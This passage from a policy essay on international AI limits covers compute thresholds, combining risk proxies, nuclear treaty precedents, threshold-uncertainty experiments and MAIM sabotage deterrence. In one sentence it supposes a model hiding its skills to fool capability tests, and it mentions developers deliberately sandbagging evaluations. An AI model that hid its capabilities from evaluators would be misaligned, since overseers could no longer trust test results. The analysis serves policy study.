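Compute is the only proxy a government can use to stop a dangerous model before it exists, but its relationship to danger also shifts the most predictably. More direct measures of danger become available later, and outsiders need a company's permission to use them and, as METR found at Anthropic, to publish the results.

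The current record may also make tests look harder to game than they would be under a treaty. Developers now mostly want high scores, which attract customers and investors, but they would want low ones if a high score meant a halt. They could leave certain skills out of a model's training until after the test, or test it with poor tools and too little time. An inspector can catch exaggeration by asking for a demonstration, but proving that a model could have done better is much harder.

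### Moving the line or combining proxies

If a threshold stops tracking the danger, the obvious fix is to keep updating it. Several participants in Field and colleagues' study wanted rules that adapt, and one expected any threshold chosen now to look "pretty silly" later. Five clearly preferred transparency measures, such as compulsory reporting, to fixed thresholds.

Governments could lower a compute cap on a published schedule, for instance by two-thirds every January, so that everyone would know the limit years ahead. But if the compute needed for a given ability fell ninefold a year, the cap would be nine times too high after two years. Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan, which ties the cap to test scores, would correct such errors as long as the tests keep working. However, nobody would know next year's limit in advance, and a developer that disliked it could dispute the test. A committee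 that set the cap could respond to evidence that neither the schedule nor the tests account for, but each decision would invite lobbying.

Lowering the cap also makes it harder to enforce. The sixteen H100 chips that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored need two years to reach the treaty's cap. With methods improving threefold a year, the equivalent cap after two years would be 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The same chips could reach that in about eleven weeks, so inspectors would have to monitor much smaller groups of chips.

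Governments can also combine proxies. Suppose two measures each miss a dangerous model 20 per cent of the time and flag a harmless one 10 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. If governments stop development when either measure flags a model, they miss only 4 per cent of dangerous models but stop 19 per cent of harmless ones. If they require both flags, they stop 1 per cent of harmless models but miss 36 per cent of dangerous ones. The first rule is better if the danger is irreversible. It works best with measures that fail for different reasons, such as compute and a test of ability. Two tests of ability would add less, because a model that hid its skills could fool both.

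Most of the experts Schuett and colleagues surveyed wanted several kinds of threshold, each with its own purpose. For example, compute could determine which models need scrutiny before training, and capability tests could determine how to handle them afterwards. This uses compute for what it does best, but a small, unexpectedly capable model would fall below the compute threshold and never be tested, and better methods make such models more likely.

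A more ambitious approach would combine all the evidence into one estimate of risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to compare ways of doing this. One of them uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of possible causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. In a model of a cyberattack, for instance, the later stages can succeed only if the earlier ones do. New test results or incidents change the probabilities at the relevant points, and those changes carry through to the estimate of harm. Such a model can combine compute, test scores and real accidents, but it needs many probabilities, and experts find it hard to supply reliable ones.

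An estimated chance of danger might track the danger better than any single proxy, but it would be much harder to use as a threshold for stopping. Suppose two governments agree to stop development when their estimate reaches 25 per cent. One starts at 1 per cent and the other at 10 per cent. Both then see a test result that is ten times as likely if the danger is real. The first government's estimate rises to about 9 per cent and the second's to about 53 per cent. Both have used the same data and calculated correctly, but only the second concludes that it should stop.

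## Whether rivals can keep to an arbitrary line

Two governments that disagree about the odds of danger could still agree to be bound by a number, such as the draft treaty's cap of 10^24 operations. But nobody can show that the danger begins between 10^24 and 2 × 10^24, so a government that goes slightly over the cap has done nothing obviously reckless. It can usually find a respectable excuse too, perhaps that the run took longer than planned or that the inspectors counted some failed attempts.

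If a country exceeds the last accepted figure by 10 per cent each time, its twenty-fifth run will be more than ten times the original cap. At each step, its rival must either overlook the extra tenth or end a treaty it values. Overlooking it usually looks better, and both governments know that. But neither knows how large an excess the other will tolerate. One may think that 20 per cent over is within the spirit of the agreement, while the other has privately decided to withdraw at 15. The nuclear firebreak is less exposed to this problem, since a country has either used a nuclear weapon or it hasn't.

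### How a number can become a line

The usual reply is that a number only has to stand out once governments have agreed on it. Before they sign, there is little more reason to choose 10^24 than 2 × 10^24. Afterwards, 10^24 is in the treaty, ministers have defended it in public, and each government knows that the other knows it. A country that wants 2 × 10^24 has to propose a new number with none of those advantages. Years of compliance make the agreed number even more familiar.

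Lawyers often say that the law has to draw the line somewhere, as it does with the drink-driving limit. In a well-known 1928 dissent, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that courts should accept the legislature's choice of such a line unless it was far from anything reasonable. The principle is less help to rival states, because courts and police enforce a drink-driving limit, and nobody can enforce a limit on a great power in that way.

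Another argument comes from writing about slippery slopes. A small concession does little harm if the people who make it can still refuse the next one, but some concessions make the next refusal harder. A company that gets permission for a larger training run may earn more from the resulting model and spend some of it on lobbying for another exception. Officials who approved the first exception will find it awkward to oppose one just like it. A government that expects this can choose a limit early, while the temptation to exceed it is weak, and treat any breach as the loss of the whole limit. Its choice is then between keeping 10^24 and having no limit it can rely on. If it compared only 10^24 with 1.1 × 10^24, it would choose the larger run every time. Some writers call this kind of limit a Schelling fence.

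A person can keep to an arbitrary line by willpower, but two rivals must also each believe that the other would risk the treaty over a difference of a tenth. Two well-known numbers from nuclear arms control illustrate what can happen.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The cap on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974 was highly arbitrary. The Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev (2007), in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, recalled that the delegations finished the text in about three weeks and had it printed on treaty paper with a blank space for the number. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev agreed on the number at their Moscow summit.

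Accounts differ on whether the limit was lowered or raised to 150 kilotons. A former American official told Timerbaev that the American military had wanted 600. Henry Kissinger thought this too high, agreed on 200 with the Soviet foreign minister, and later had Nixon ask for 150. But according to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the American arms control agency had recommended 75. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, and Kissinger raised it to 150 after learning overnight that the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Ernest Graves, an army general who worked on the American weapons programme, remembered an initial proposal of 50, which officials tripled so that designers could keep improving warheads.

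None of these accounts describes anyone working out the yield at which testing becomes dangerous. Van der Vink and Paine think the 150-kiloton limit was chosen mainly because it hardly hindered the American programme. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since large explosions in Nevada damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union had a remote site in the Arctic.

The negotiators did care about having a single number. Soviet weapons agencies had wanted a quota, with one or two tests a year above a megaton, three or four at 500 kilotons, and so on for smaller yields. Timerbaev's delegation saw that this would require very complex monitoring, which the Soviet Union would not accept. Schelling had predicted that few parties would agree to this kind of elaborate limit.

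Both countries also had time to prepare, because the limit did not take effect until the spring of 1976. They used the delay to test large warheads, including some American devices with two to seven times the permitted yield. Graves says he and his colleagues insisted on the delay for this purpose. If an AI treaty had a similar delay, companies would probably rush to finish their largest training runs before the limit took effect.

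Designers could not predict yields exactly, so even a test meant to comply might exceed the limit. The two governments therefore agreed to what officials called the "whoops" clause. According to the text that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reproduces, "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations.

The worst disputes were about measurement. Each side estimated the size of the other's explosions mainly from seismic waves, and American officials put the uncertainty of their method at a factor of two, so a 150-kiloton explosion would give a reading between 75 and 300 kilotons 95 per cent of the time. Their formula also came largely from tests in Nevada, where hot rock absorbs much of the energy. The cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site transmits more of it, so the same bomb gave a higher reading there. When American scientists applied the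 Nevada formula to their own 80-kiloton test in Alaska, they got a reading of 300 kilotons.

American officials corrected for the difference in rock, but by only about half as much as the data suggested, to be sure of catching violations. From 1981 to 1990 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, reported in 1988 that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests might have best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. The same methods put about as many American tests over it. OTA concluded that one would expect such readings if both countries were complying. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed a failure to allow for geology.

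In 1988 Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the Americans measure the yield of an American nuclear test with a method that the Reagan administration preferred to seismology. The method gave 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic instruments, which the Americans had called unreliable, showed 140 kilotons, which was within the legal limit.

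Measurement error makes honest governments look guilty more often than it hides serious cheating. Under a 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, if yields can be measured only to within a factor of two, a government would have to stay below about 84 kilotons to keep its chance of appearing to break the limit to one in twenty. If the uncertainty were a factor of 1.3, the government could test up to about 120 kilotons at the same risk. Similarly, if outsiders could estimate a country's training compute to within a factor of two, a run at nine-tenths of the cap would look like a breach 38 per cent of the time, while a run at twice the cap would look legal only one time in forty. A country that repeated the larger run would soon be caught, but one that stayed just under the cap would often have to answer false suspicions.

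The treaty included an exchange of geological data and past yields that could have settled much of the argument, but the exchange depended on ratification, which took until 1990. So for fourteen years the two countries observed the limit without the checks they had designed for it, while carrying out about 500 tests. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that we still do not know whether the Soviet Union ever went over 150 kilotons, or how often the United States did so by accident. But yields did not climb to 200 and then 300 kilotons, even though one side spent much of the period accusing the other of cheating.

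The test ban is good evidence that rivals can keep to an arbitrary numerical limit, but this limit was easy to keep to. Timerbaev says both countries had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads by the early 1970s, and more accurate missiles later made high yields less important. A cap of 10^24 operations, by contrast, would stop work that both sides very much want to do.

### Eight kilograms of plutonium

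The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, uses a threshold called the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. For plutonium, this is 8 kilograms. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms, and the agency's figure allows for manufacturing losses, so the 8-kilogram figure has a better physical basis than 150 kilotons did.

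Critics have long said that the International Atomic Energy Agency's figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium is too high. The American government has disclosed that 4 kilograms can be enough for a weapon. In the 1990s, analysts at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed lowering the figure to 1 kilogram, because a skilled designer could get a smaller but still devastating explosion from that amount. The agency did not change its figure.

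Large plants can't meet even that standard by measurement alone. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, its records could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japanese officials disclosed that a plant at Tokai had recovered about 206 kilograms less than expected over 25 years. They later reduced the unexplained amount to 59 kilograms.

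The number has survived all this partly because it does not limit what a country may own. Inspectors use it to plan how often to visit a plant and how small a loss they should try to detect. A country may own 8 kilograms, but it must declare everything it has, so hiding 7 kilograms breaks the rules. When South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had once secretly separated less than a gram of plutonium, the agency's governing board treated it as a serious matter.

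An AI treaty could divide the work in a similar way. A compute figure would determine how closely inspectors looked, while the main duty would be to declare every large cluster of chips and what it was doing. The treaty would still need a number to define "large", but a government caught hiding a cluster would find it much harder to defend itself than one that had declared a run and gone a tenth over the compute figure. However, a duty to declare wouldn't stop anybody from building a dangerous model openly.

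### Experiments with a hidden threshold

People chose both nuclear numbers as limits. Agreement would not change where a real danger point lies, such as the start of runaway self-improvement. Economists have studied how people behave when they share such a danger and don't know where it begins.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten. They had climate change in mind but did not tell the students. Each student started with €31 and could spend up to €11 of it on poker chips for the group, ten at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips to reach a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students could propose a group target and pledge an amount, but neither was binding.

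In one version, everyone knew that the threshold was 150. If each student bought 15 chips, at a cost of €6, each would finish with €32.50. If nobody bought any, each would finish with €16. Eight of the ten groups reached the threshold, and the other two failed because one student in each bought far fewer chips than promised. When the size of the loss was uncertain, anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups reached the threshold.

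Groups did far worse when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. They bought 77 on average, and only one group in ten bought enough to have any chance of reaching the threshold. That group had a 7 per cent chance, and it failed.

The students' incentives explain the difference. Suppose the group is about to reach exactly the 150 chips it needs. A student who keeps back a €1 chip brings the €15 loss on everyone, including himself. If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the group's total is in that range, one missing chip raises the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. Keeping the chip then saves the student €1 but costs him 20 cents on average, 15 from the added risk and 5 that the chip would have paid him. The ten members together lose €2 for each chip kept back, so they would all do better if nobody kept any.

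In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. They ran the game with 500 students, using several ranges of possible tipping points, all centred on 150 chips. By the same arithmetic, a player gains by keeping back an expensive chip once the range is wider than about 16 chips.

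| Threshold | Cost to a student of keeping back a €1 chip | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six other groups in the second row each had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. When the range was only ten chips wider, every group lost.

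Better information about a threshold helps less if it comes late. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a ten-round game in which some groups unexpectedly received a more precise estimate of the threshold halfway through. Groups that received no warning had on average a 42 per cent chance of avoiding the loss. The chance was 38 per cent when the warning put the threshold within 30 per cent of its central value, and 61 per cent when it put the threshold within 10 per cent. With only ten groups of each kind, that improvement could have been luck. Groups that knew the threshold from the start had a 90 per cent chance.

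Nobody can locate a hidden AI threshold to within 10 per cent, or probably even to within a factor of ten. The students at least knew the odds, and people in similar games cooperated even less when they didn't know them. Taken at face value, these experiments predict that rival governments would announce a sensible limit, promise roughly to respect it and then do much less than they promised.

There are two reasons for caution about that prediction. First, the more people stand to lose, the wider the range of uncertainty they can tolerate. If the students had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, keeping back a chip would have become profitable only once the range was about 158 chips wide. Governments that expect a runaway AI to destroy them might therefore cooperate where the students did not. Second, contributions in the game add up, so a student can hope that others will make up the shortfall.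 With AI, the most advanced project alone may cross the threshold for everybody, and one country can't make up for another's haste by holding back.

Unlike the danger point, an agreed upstream line is in a place everyone knows, but nothing happens automatically to a country that crosses it. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that when countries know where a catastrophe begins and the stakes are high enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement" to avoid it. An agreed limit of 10^24 operations has no such enforcement, because exceeding it does not in itself set off the catastrophe. The students facing the widest range could also name a target, but 82 per cent of them bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

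The players had no way to punish each other, however, and they played for real only once. A fine of slightly more than 80 cents for each missing chip would have made it cheaper to buy the chips. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend treaties with built-in penalties, such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. For AI, the obvious equivalent would be to cut off the supply of computer chips to a country that broke the cap, but this would do little to a country that made its own.

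### Deterrence by sabotage

A penalty could also be an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed this with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under MAIM, a state that seeks dominance through AI should expect its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds, so no state should think the attempt worthwhile.

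A rival would escalate in steps, beginning with covert sabotage, such as interfering with a training run, and then moving to open cyberattacks. If those failed, it could bomb data centres and eventually threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that states already face something like this threat, since the largest projects need enormous buildings that are hard to hide or defend. They want governments to make the standoff more stable by agreeing on which projects are acceptable, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. States would not need to trust each other, because each could protect itself.

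*Refining MAIM*, a critique published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in a series for its staff's individual views, sets out seven conditions for deterrence. Three concern the red line. A rival must be unable to reach the danger without crossing it, others must be able to see the crossing, and everyone must know in advance what counts as crossing it. The other four concern whether the attacker can act, whether it will, whether the damage would outweigh the gain, and whether the target weighs consequences at all.

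Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research, with thousands of AI systems at work, as a red line. He expects such a process to take months and to be visible enough for rivals to disrupt. The essay objects that this is the last possible moment to react. AI's share of research also grows gradually, so a state can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Foreign spies would have to tell from outside when the line had been crossed, though even the developers can't reliably predict what their next model will do. In 2026, METR could not precisely measure the acceleration at Anthropic even from inside the company, which supports this objection.

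Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipate this objection and argue that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. The essay calls this circular because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a crossing it can't see, and it would be able to see the crossing only if the threat worked. The state could instead threaten something else the rival values until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be a much more dangerous kind of blackmail.

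Sabotage may also be too weak. Developers keep saved copies of a model during training, so they can return to one from before the damage. The essay notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably hit only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games its author has seen, the American and Chinese teams routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both teams but stopped neither. A state that thinks it is competing for permanent dominance would readily accept a delay of a few months.

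Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, adds that the threat works only if each government believes that superintelligence is possible, that its rival believes this too, and that the rival would risk a war to prevent it. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Superintelligence is far harder to define than a bomb, and a government under pressure might prefer to pretend nothing was happening. Mowshowitz still thinks states should be able to carry out such a plan if they need to.

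The MIRI essay keeps a role for deterrence but recommends moving the red line to something outsiders can observe much earlier, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Any limit on those would be arbitrary, and the essay concedes that it would delay some of AI's benefits. But a rival could see a breach while there was still time to respond.

### The temptation to strike early

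If states can recognise a decisive jump only in hindsight, a state that waits for proof will act too late. Suppose a government rates the harm to itself from attacking its rival's data centres at 10, and the harm from letting the rival gain a decisive lead at 100. If it could count on a clear sign just before the jump, it would wait for it. Without one, an attack looks worthwhile as soon as the chance of a jump in the near future passes 10 per cent, even though at that point there is still about a 90 per cent chance that no such jump is coming.

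The rival can make the same calculation, so it may hide its chips, spread them among civilian buildings or hurry to finish before an attack comes. Each of these makes the first government more suspicious, even if neither government wants a war. Some people conclude that the only stable arrangement is a joint AI project under international oversight, though governments would still have to check that nobody was running a separate project in secret.

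Even a limited attack could be mistaken for the start of a larger one. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* makes this point about Schelling's proposal to show resolve over Berlin with a few nuclear strikes. The Soviets might have had trouble judging the size and purpose of those strikes, taken them for the start of a general war and responded with a full-scale attack. Disabling a data centre is far less violent than a nuclear strike, but a government could easily misread it in the same way, especially if the same computers also served its armed forces.

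States have often held back from preventive attacks, and Mowshowitz thinks they usually do so even when attacking would make strategic sense. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it, but Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Neither government faced a rival that might become unstoppable within months, so these cases are weak evidence of what a frightened government would do about AI.

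An upstream line could reduce the pressure to strike, because if each government can confirm that the other is well below the danger, neither has to act on a 10 per cent suspicion. But an apparent breach must not automatically trigger an attack. American analysts overestimated the yields of Soviet tests for years because they had not allowed properly for the rock beneath the test site, which led to a series of angry reports to Congress. Under a policy of sabotage, the same mistake about a training run could have led to an attack on a country that was keeping its word. A treaty could lower that risk by excusing small overshoots, as the "whoops" clause did, and by requiring an inspection before any penalty. Both provisions would give a cheat more time, so the line would have to be further from the danger.
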